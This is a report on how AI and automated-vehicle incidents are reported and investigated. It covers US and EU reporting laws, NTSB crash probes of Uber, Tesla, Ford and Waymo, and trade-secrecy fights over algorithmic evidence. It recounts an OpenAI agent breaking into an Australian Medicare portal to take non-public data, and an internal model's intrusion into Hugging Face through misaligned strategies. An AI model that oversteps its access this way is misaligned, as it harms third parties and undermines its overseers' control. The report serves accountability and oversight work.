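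| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
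| Article 73 | Vendors of high-risk systems | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

*New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers, gives New York's revenue threshold and deadline. The Digital Omnibus set the European dates when it amended the EU AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

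New York originally planned to define a safety incident as one causing at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars in damage. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final text instead adopts California's definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

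Neither a wrongful debt nor a wrongly stopped benefit would qualify. Article 73 is broader because it covers breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory fraud score might have to be reported once the reporting duty applies. It also bars a vendor from altering the system, before telling the authorities, in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

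Much of what companies report will stay out of public view. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary. European authorities must protect trade secrets and source code in the information they receive. In New York, a company could invoke the trade secrets exemption in the state's freedom of information law. None of the three laws requires the company to notify the person harmed, who may never learn that a report exists.

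The deadlines also start only when the company becomes aware of an incident, so they do not limit how long it can take to notice one.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not find out for almost three months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. It then retrieved public and non-public data from the portal, which belongs to another agency, Services Australia.

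| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
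| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security officials have been told | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach | 97 |

These dates are in Australian time; in California it was still 18 June when the agent got in. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press story, dates the breach to 18 July. An investigator who relied on that date would request logs for the wrong month and find no record of the breach.

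OpenAI discovered the incident in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A reporting deadline could not have shortened those first 54 days, but it could have shortened the next 29. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August. But on the known facts, California's definition would probably not have covered the breach, because nobody was hurt and there is no public sign that the agent deceived OpenAI, although it did get around the portal's defences.

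OpenAI's email notice caused further delay because it described a "security vulnerability", and staff dealt with it as one of many tips about software flaws. OpenAI had earlier made a similar judgement about a more serious case, in which one of its internal models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company at first understood that intrusion primarily as a security issue. It later concluded that models had used misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. The label matters to an investigator because a software flaw calls for a repair, while investigating an agent's unintended conduct requires its prompts, reasoning and tool calls.

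By September the government could examine the flaw itself, and its testers confirmed that it existed. This shows that the agent could have used the flaw, but not what the agent did. Services Australia may also have had logs from its own server, though it has not published any. If it kept them for 90 days, a fairly common period, the entries for 19 June would have expired on 17 September, a week after OpenAI's email and about two days before the prime minister's office heard of it. Staff were also repairing the portal while they investigated, which was sensible security practice, but each repair changes the machine, so they would have needed to copy it first. The government later closed the portal and moved the data.

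Officials depended on OpenAI for an account of the agent's actions. ABC News reports that the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said that until the technical briefing the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had done. OpenAI had offered supporting evidence in its first email, but as of 25 September neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined an independent copy of the portal's code in the Internet Archive, which saves public web pages. The code directed visitors to a guest entrance that needed no password. Martin suggested that the agent may simply have followed that direction, and that the files it supposedly wrote to the server could have been chart images that the portal generated on every request.

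The archived script he links to dates from April 2025, fourteen months before the breach, and it cannot show what the agent sent. The innocent explanation also fits poorly with OpenAI's email, in which the company told Services Australia that the model had made the server carry out instructions through the public reporting interface, read parts of internal program files, and created and read back a small test file. The archive is good evidence that the portal was poorly protected, but only the logs could show how far the agent went beyond ordinary use.

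The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review, and its *Terms of Reference* covered AI firms' duties to notify and cooperate. In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not release the full report, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The recommendation on reporting is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Ministers plan to go further, with a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government rapidly. For now, disclosure of such incidents in Australia rests largely on commitments like OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*,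 which the company published six days after its email and describes as voluntary.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the company received the crucial record within moments of the crash, and the parties disputed what happened to it afterwards. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he looked away to pick up a dropped phone. The car ran off the end of the road and hit a parked truck. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

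Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* uses court records to trace the data. The car automatically uploaded a "collision snapshot" showing what its cameras had detected, and Tesla's servers confirmed receipt. The car then "unlinked" its own copy. Unlinking marks a file for deletion, but the contents usually remain until new data overwrites them. A Tesla software engineer testified that somebody at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy as well.

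Two months after the crash, a Florida police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre for a meeting arranged by a Tesla lawyer. One was the Autopilot control unit, which held the snapshot. A technician downloaded data from the other computer and told the officer that the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data on the day of the visit. Switching the unit on can start a software update, which could have overwritten the snapshot.

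For years Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have the data. In 2024 the plaintiffs retrieved the computers, which the police had kept for five years, and hired a hacker known online as greentheonly. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held, but greentheonly objected, and the plaintiffs obtained a forensic copy instead. This is a complete duplicate of the unit's storage, including files marked for deletion. Thadani and Siddiqui report that the two sides agreed the terms, while Electrek (2025) says the court ordered the copy. Within minutes of opening it, greentheonly found the key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

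Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist, thinks the expert may have used a memory card behind the dashboard, which can hold data going back to the day of purchase. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), he advises letting nobody touch the computer after a serious crash and keeping a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has handled it.

At trial, both sides relied on the recovered data, which showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path through the truck. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending, which would mean Autopilot failed to prevent the harm. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that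 they also argued Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and done more to keep drivers attentive.

Electrek accuses Tesla of lying about the data. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and denied any impropriety. Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla's failure to produce the data was intentional. Federal courts normally require a finding of intent before telling a jury to infer that lost electronic evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it. Bloom did order Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving the data.

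On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $243 million against it. The law firm WSHB, writing from the defence side, puts the punitive part at $200 million. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the data dispute had probably influenced the verdict significantly. Tesla said it would appeal, and on 29 August it asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award, arguing that the data dispute was irrelevant.

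The plaintiffs' success depended on a computer that the police happened to keep, and the same method may not work again. According to greentheonly, Tesla has since tightened access to its cars' data, and he could not extract the snapshot from a similar crash today.

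## Investigating automated-vehicle crashes with the manufacturer's help

The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* had to hire a hacker to read the car's computer. The NTSB usually gets this kind of data through its *party system*, in which it admits manufacturers and others to the fact-finding under rules of conduct. The manufacturer's engineers help retrieve and decode the data under the board's direction.

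The board needs the manufacturer's help. According to NTSB's *The Party System*, it has about 400 employees and investigates roughly 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, most of them in aviation. It may also need knowledge that only the vendor has, such as what each field in a log means.

### How the party system works

The investigator-in-charge, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) official who runs the case, decides whom to admit as a party. In a highway case, nobody has a right to be one. Under the NTSB's rules, a party must be a person, company or agency whose staff, activities or products played some part in the accident, and it must be able to send qualified technical people, so a bereaved family would rarely qualify.

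Each representative signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which forbids parties from withholding relevant information from the board. A company that reviews its own procedures because of the accident must tell the board and hand over the findings. If the findings contain privileged material, the company must identify it, and the board decides whether it is relevant and whether the public needs to see it.

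The investigator-in-charge assigns the parties' staff to groups, each of which documents one aspect of the accident under an NTSB chair. Members record the facts in joint field notes, which they all sign. A member who disputes something still signs but writes the objection into the notes. The chair later drafts a factual report. Members can comment on the draft, but the chair does not need their agreement.

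The board can subpoena records and take custody of wreckage, and it alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence or extracts data from it. The company's engineers often have the only tools that can read a file, so they may extract the data and explain the output to the group. The company marks each page it considers confidential. The board may show those pages to other parties, but it must protect them as far as it can. In return for early access to the evidence, parties agree not to release investigative information without permission, and not to comment publicly on the likely cause until the board adopts its final report.

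Parties take part only in the fact-finding. They can propose findings, a probable cause and recommendations, but NTSB staff do the analysis alone and the board's members adopt the conclusions. This division makes sense because a manufacturer has a stake in who gets the blame. Other members of a group can check its claim about what a sensor recorded much more easily than its judgement about how much the sensor's failure mattered.

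| Provision | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 49 U.S.C. § 1114(b) | When the board may disclose trade secrets and other confidential information |
| 49 U.S.C. § 1114(d) | Voice and video recordings from road vehicles: the board may not publish them, but must publish relevant transcripts and still images |
| 49 U.S.C. § 1134(d) and 49 CFR § 831.9 | Subpoenas, entry, and control over testing |
| 49 U.S.C. § 1154(b) and 49 CFR Part 835 | The bar on using board reports in damages suits |
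| 49 CFR § 831.11 | Admission and removal of parties |
| 49 CFR § 831.13 | Limits on what parties may release |
| 49 CFR § 831.14 | Parties' proposed findings |

The statute published on GovInfo lets the board share trade secrets with another federal agency, a congressional committee with jurisdiction, or a court under an order that keeps them confidential. The board may also disclose them to the public to protect health and safety. It must usually let the company comment first, but can skip this step if the delay would endanger people. It must always disclose the information in a way "designed to preserve its confidentiality", which for a public report presumably means printing no more than the finding requires. According to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Disclosure, availability, and use of information*, Congress extended this power in May 2024 from trade secrets to other kinds of confidential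 information.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test its own driving system hit and killed her at 39 mph. Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, was the vendor, integrator and operator, because it had written the software, installed it in the Volvo and put the car on the road. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed.

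The board's automation group consisted of an NTSB investigator, the Uber division's chief of staff and a senior technical adviser from Volvo. The car had radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Uber gave investigators a summary of the data and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The investigators used the sensor output to build a timeline, which they published in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

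| Seconds before impact | What the system took Herzberg for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle (radar) | No prediction |
| 5.2 | An unknown object (lidar) | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
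| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, but now partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system detected her early and kept tracking her, but it never recognised that she was crossing the road. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as an object with no history of movement. It gave vehicles and bicycles the "goal" of travelling along their lane, and gave unknown objects no goal. Even correctly classifying her as a pedestrian might not have been enough, because the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk.

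The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, as WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* also notes. Uber had programmed it to respond to an emergency with "action suppression", a one-second pause in which it held back planned braking while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. Uber said it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently. When the pause ended, about 0.2 seconds remained. The system would then brake hard, at up to 7 m/s², only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound a warning and slow gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

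A rough calculation suggests that the earlier errors mattered more than the widely discussed pause. The car was about 50 metres from Herzberg 2.6 seconds before impact. It needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake, ignoring any processing delay. A correct prediction at that moment could have prevented the crash without emergency braking. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was less than 25 metres away and could not have stopped within those limits, with or without the pause. Immediate braking would still have reduced the impact speed, perhaps enough to save her life.

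The car's inward-facing camera showed the safety driver looking down towards the place where she had put her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) treated her distraction as a typical effect of supervising automation, and therefore as something Uber should have expected. So investigators examined the company as well as the car, including its safety policies, how it trained safety drivers, its decision to put one person in each car instead of two, and what it changed after the crash.

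Investigators found that Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its safety drivers poorly and lacked staff with a background in safety management. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo features available while its own system was driving, which showed that the safeguard had been feasible. A safety board can learn from a later repair like this, although US courts generally don't accept one as proof of negligence.

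The board named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's three organisational failings as contributing factors and traced them all to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board left the misclassification out of the statement of probable cause and described it in a separate finding as a limitation whose risk Uber had failed to manage. That seems reasonable for software that everyone knew was unfinished, but someone who read only the statement of probable cause might conclude that the software had worked.

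### The Tesla crash in Mountain View

Five days after Herzberg's death, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was driving to work in Mountain View, California, with his Tesla Model X on Autopilot. The car left its lane, entered the gore (the paved wedge between a motorway and its exit ramp) and hit the end of a concrete barrier.

According to the board's preliminary report, the car began to steer left seven seconds before impact while following another vehicle. Four seconds before impact, it was no longer following a vehicle. Over the last three seconds it accelerated from 62 to about 71 mph, and neither the car nor Huang braked or steered away. The Truth About Cars' *NTSB* (2020) reproduces a statement in which Tesla said its logs showed no hands on the wheel for the last six seconds. Tesla also said Huang had a clear view of the barrier for about five seconds and 150 metres.

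The NTSB's case page, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, gives a probable cause with two parts. Autopilot steered the car into the gore because of the system's limitations, and Huang did not respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. Tesla's ineffective monitoring of driver attention contributed to the crash.

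The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports the board's finding that Autopilot had steered towards the same area days before the crash, and that Huang had corrected it in time. He had told relatives that this happened there repeatedly. His earlier correction shows that an attentive driver could prevent the crash, and even an inattentive driver would not have hit the barrier if the car had stayed in its lane. The steering error and the inattention were therefore both but-for causes. Tesla said that the crash could have happened only if Huang was not paying attention, which may be strictly true but leaves out the other necessary condition, the steering error.

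The barrier's condition affected how badly Huang was hurt, though it did not cause the crash. A crash attenuator, a device that crumples to absorb an impact, should have protected the end of the concrete, but an earlier collision had crushed the device. The California Highway Patrol had not reported the damage, and the state transport department was slow to make such repairs. The Almanac reports that the board found Huang would probably have survived if a working attenuator had been in place. An investigator who asked only why the car left its lane would have missed the attenuator's role.

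ISHN's *Tesla crash investigation yields 9 NTSB safety recommendations* reports that the board issued nine new recommendations and repeated seven older ones. The board had been asking for better data recording since 2017, after investigating a fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida. It wanted the Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand an automated system's part in a crash, and the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to use that definition as a benchmark for new vehicles. The data would have to be "readily available" at least to NTSB and NHTSA investigators, who would then depend less on the manufacturer to find and decode it. In 2020, the year of the Mountain View report, the board classified the government's response as unacceptable.

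### How Tesla lost its party status

Tesla was initially a party to the Mountain View investigation. That arrangement ended within three weeks, and Tesla and the investigating agency disagreed about who had ended it. *Behind Tesla's War of Words With the Federal Agency* (Korosec, 2018) reports that on 27 March Tesla promised to share no more details until the investigation was over, but on 30 March it published the log data about Huang's hands and his view of the barrier.

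On 6 April the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, phoned Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. According to Sumwalt's letter to Musk, which the NTSB (2018) placed in the public docket, he warned that the board typically removes parties that break the rules, and Musk replied that Tesla wanted to remain a party. Around 10 April Tesla issued another statement, this time blaming Huang, whose family had hired a law firm. Sumwalt called the statement incomplete and analytical, and objected that it speculated about the cause. On 11 April he told Musk that the board had revoked Tesla's party status.

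Tesla maintained that it had withdrawn. In a statement quoted in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* (Korosec, 2018), the company called it "unacceptable" that the agreement would stop it from releasing information for over a year. It also accused the board of releasing incomplete information and caring more about headlines than safety. Tesla gave inconsistent dates for the withdrawal. In a statement issued on Wednesday 11 April, it gave the date as "today", but the next day it gave the date as Tuesday. The board's account is better documented, but both may be partly true, since Tesla could have learned that the board was removing it and then announced that it was leaving.

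Tesla had a fair point about the length of the silence, since a company that believes its product is safe has to watch others discuss a crash for a year or more. But its March release shows why the board insists on silence. The release said how many seconds Huang's hands were off the wheel, but not that the car had steered itself left and sped up. Nobody outside the investigation could add those facts, because Tesla held the logs.

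The board's legal powers did not depend on Tesla's status as a party, so it could still subpoena records and testimony, keep the wreckage and control the testing. Tesla promised to keep giving technical help, and it remained a party to two other NTSB investigations, of a crash in Culver City and a battery fire in Lake Forest. The final Mountain View findings are based on performance data downloaded from the car. Tesla lost its place in the working groups and its right to submit proposed findings, so removal probably hurt the company more than the board. The outcome might have been different if Tesla had refused to explain the data, because a subpoena works best when the investigator already knows what to ask for.

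### Relying on the company to read its own data

Critics of the party system can fairly object that investigators see the data as the manufacturer presents it. If Uber's playback had left out one sensor, the Tempe group might never have known. The board's work on Ford's BlueCruise shows both how much investigators depend on the manufacturer and how they can work around that dependence.

Ford's BlueCruise steers the car and controls its speed on certain roads. The driver can let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road, and a camera monitors the driver's gaze. In February and March 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es in this hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. The NTSB published its final report on both crashes, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, on 31 March 2026.

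Without Ford's support, neither the board nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on. Ford itself had to get a special tool from the company that supplied the driver-monitoring system before it could retrieve that system's data. Even then there were large gaps:

| Source of data | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Main BlueCruise module | Did not record the crash | Recorded only the last 2 seconds before it |
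| Forward-facing camera | No images | Images of very low resolution |
| Driver-monitoring module | Last 5 seconds of gaze | Last 5 seconds of gaze and one image |
| Continuous BlueCruise data sent to Ford | Stopped 5 minutes 30 seconds before the crash | Nothing from the trip |

Ford suggested that the module in San Antonio had failed to record because the crash cut its power. Police photographs and body-camera footage showed that the car still had enough power to flash its hazard lights after the crash. This weakens Ford's explanation but does not disprove it, since the module could have lost power while the lights still had it. The board never established why the module failed to record, but it could at least test Ford's account against evidence that Ford did not control.

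In Philadelphia the investigators ran their own experiment. The monitoring data indicated that the driver had looked towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, yet she did not react to the stopped cars. The one image showed her holding a rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. The investigators seated a test driver in the same position in a similar Mach-E and had him look at a phone held there. The system consistently classified him as looking at the windscreen. This proves that the driver could have been looking at a phone without setting off an alert, but not that she was. The board concluded that she was probably using one, and that impairment from substance use and her speed, 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, were also involved.

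The data Ford handed over also exposed a weakness in Ford's design. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road for a total of one second, in glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and at the central screen the rest of the time. Each glance at the road reset the timer for a distraction warning, so the system counted him as attentive. Because Ford supplied this data, it is unlikely to have been hiding damaging evidence.

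The best reply to the objection is therefore that investigators can check a company's account against police footage, physical damage, other parties' records and their own tests, and can remove a party from the investigation if it withholds information. This reply is strong when independent evidence exists, but much weaker for internal matters, such as how the software weighed two conflicting sensor readings, where the manufacturer may hold every record. Mandatory recording would help in both situations, because a company could no longer choose what data its cars keep.

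### Cruise and the regulator's redacted reports

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, gave regulators an incomplete account of a 2023 crash. It dealt with them as a regulated company, without the supervised working groups used in an NTSB investigation. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

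Cruise staff met officials the next day and played a video of the crash, but they did not tell them about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the footage it saw ended at the first stop. The department learned of the dragging from another agency, received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise said it had shown the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed the episode for Cruise, concluded that staff had intended to show officials the dragging on video without describing it, and that a bad internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video clearly. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators more than any plan to deceive.

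Cruise's first crash reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA, and then to a $500,000 criminal fine, admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Investigators can learn from the meetings to ask for the original file and the vehicle's logs rather than rely on a presentation.

Cruise had to file its reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021. For driver-assistance systems like Autopilot and BlueCruise, the order covers certain serious crashes in which the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA publishes a database of the reports, but a company can ask it to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. Tesla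 routinely made this request in the order's early years. As a result, outsiders could count Tesla's crashes but could not tell whether, for example, a car had braked too late or another driver had hit it from behind.

The crash counts are unreliable because a carmaker cannot report a crash it does not know about, so the company with the best monitoring can appear to have the most dangerous cars. The NTSB found that Tesla had submitted 2,439 reports by the end of 2025, about 85% of the total for driver-assistance systems, while nine carmakers had submitted fewer than ten each. Tesla's cars automatically send it data that reveals many crashes. Ford's system did not transmit whether the airbags had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later when the NTSB asked about it.

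### Waymo and the remote assistant

In January 2026 the board opened an investigation into Waymo's driverless taxis, which had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) cites the school district's figure of about two dozen incidents by that month. None involved a collision, and Waymo said it was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

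The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident on 12 January. A Waymo car with nobody in it was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a human who advises the car from a distance. The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

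The car would presumably have stayed stopped if the assistant had answered yes, so the wrong answer looks like a but-for cause. Since the car had already stopped correctly, investigators will also want to know why the software needed to ask, and why it accepted the answer while its sensors could still observe the bus. They need to know what the assistant saw as well, because a clear video and a blurred still image would point to quite different failures. That record will probably come from Waymo, as the BlueCruise data came from Ford.

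This time, however, the Austin school district is a party alongside Waymo and has its own evidence. The bus carried several external cameras, including ones that photograph vehicles passing its stop arms. The district's footage can confirm the position of the bus, its signals and the car's movements, regardless of what Waymo's logs contain.

Waymo had notified NHTSA of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, a month before the 12 January incident. The board has since added another incident, from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. It is also examining a crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child reported minor injuries, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student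 collision*. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the agency opened its own inquiry into that crash after Waymo reported it.

### Whether the government adopted the recording recommendation

The board can only make recommendations, and the government never acted on the substance of those it made in 2017. In December 2024 NHTSA amended its rule on event data recorders, the "black boxes" that nearly all new US cars carry. It lengthened the required recording from 5 seconds before a crash to 20, and raised the rate from 2 readings a second to 10. But the rule still does not require a recorder to capture whether an automated system was driving. NHTSA had planned to consider adding such data, but dropped the plan from its agenda in 2025.

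The European Union has gone further. Since July 2022 it has required new models of passenger car to have recorders that capture the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash, and since July 2024 it has required them in all new passenger cars. The rule does not mention partial automation by name, but the board believes it would in effect cover that too, since it includes automatic steering and adaptive cruise control.

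In letters of 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) closed the 2017 recommendations as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded" and replaced them with narrower ones. It asked NHTSA to require every new car capable of partial automation to record at least whether the system was available, whether it was on or had blocked an attempt to switch it on, what alerts it gave the driver and what faults occurred. It also asked that these cars automatically notify their manufacturer of any crash the manufacturer must report. The board requested a reply within 90 days, but NHTSA does not have to adopt either measure.

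## Contesting a vendor's claim of trade secrecy

A safety board can usually order a company to hand over its records, but a criminal defendant, a benefit claimant or a journalist often has to win an argument about trade secrecy to get them. In court, one side usually requests a record, the holder objects, the requester tries to show a need for it, and a judge rules.

### The request and the objections

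Cen and colleagues examined thirteen disputes or groups of disputes over automated systems, some of them much simpler than modern AI. The holders of the records generally objected either that a record would not help the requester or that producing it would be too harmful or too expensive. None of the answers suggested in the table is certain to succeed.

| Objection | Example | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
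| A description of the method is enough | Prosecutors using the DNA program TrueAllele | Show that programs fitting the same description can give different results |
| Existing studies prove that the system works | TrueAllele again | Check who wrote the studies and which version they tested |
| A person made the decision | UnitedHealth on its coverage program | Ask how often staff overruled the output |
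| The record is a trade secret | Contractors that built Michigan's MiDAS | Offer to limit who sees it |
| Disclosure would invade other people's privacy | OpenAI on its users' chats | Accept a sample without names |
| The search would cost too much | Michigan's unemployment agency | Find out how the data is stored and propose a cheaper search |
| The record does not exist | Workday on bias tests of its hiring software | Look for public statements that suggest otherwise |

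A Michigan case shows why estimates of the cost of producing records need checking. From 2013 to 2015, the state's MiDAS system issued fraud determinations against unemployment claimants without human involvement. The state auditor later reviewed more than 22,000 of these determinations and found no fraud in 93% of them. When some claimants sued the contractors, the state's unemployment agency proposed to produce its records by opening them screen by screen, printing each page and scanning the printouts. Opposing lawyers argued that a single database query could export the same data. The judge could not settle the technical point without hearing from IT staff, but would not let the agency treat the most laborious method as the starting point.

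In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminates. Workday told the court that no evaluation data existed because the tool was "an algorithm, not a model". The plaintiffs pointed to a company fact sheet describing statistical bias testing of the same tool, but the court accepted Workday's word. The plaintiffs also wanted records of who had applied and who had advanced. Workday said those records belonged to the employers who used its software, and the employers referred the plaintiffs back to Workday, whose servers held the data.

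In many of these disputes, requesters must justify their need for a record they have not seen. Cen and colleagues call this problem the "privatization of proof", because the private company that controls the evidence also controls the information an outsider would need to justify requesting it.

### TrueAllele in *Chubbs* and *Pickett*

Two American courts reached opposite conclusions about the source code of TrueAllele, a program Cybergenetics developed to interpret DNA samples that mix material from several people. The program reports a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample with how probable it is if the suspect did not. Researchers can test such a program on samples whose contributors they know, but nobody has a correct answer against which to check the ratio in a particular criminal case.

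In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California trial judge ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code, but the Court of Appeal reversed the order. The defence expert had explained the software's method in her statement to the court. The appeal judges treated her understanding of the method, along with published articles and patents, as a sign that she did not need the code. The circular problem is especially severe here, because an expert who understood less would have found it harder to say what she was looking for.

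A description of a method leaves many choices open, such as how many contributors to assume and how to treat faint signals, and it can't reveal a programming mistake.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court ordered disclosure under a protective order, which lets named people see confidential material under restrictions. The court had examined who produced the evidence for TrueAllele's reliability. Cybergenetics or law enforcement bodies had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies, and the program's developer, Mark Perlin, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed papers. Every study also predated the version used in the case. Other courts had admitted TrueAllele evidence, but they had relied on much the same studies, so their rulings added little evidence of its reliability.

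Pickett's lawyers got around the circular problem with evidence from a different program. A federal court had earlier ordered disclosure of the code for FST, a DNA program developed by New York City's medical examiner. Reviewers found that FST silently dropped some of the data from its calculation, which could overstate the case against a defendant. Neither the documentation nor the validation studies had revealed this. The discovery showed that reading the code could uncover faults that the studies had missed, which was the point in dispute, though it did not show that TrueAllele had a similar fault.

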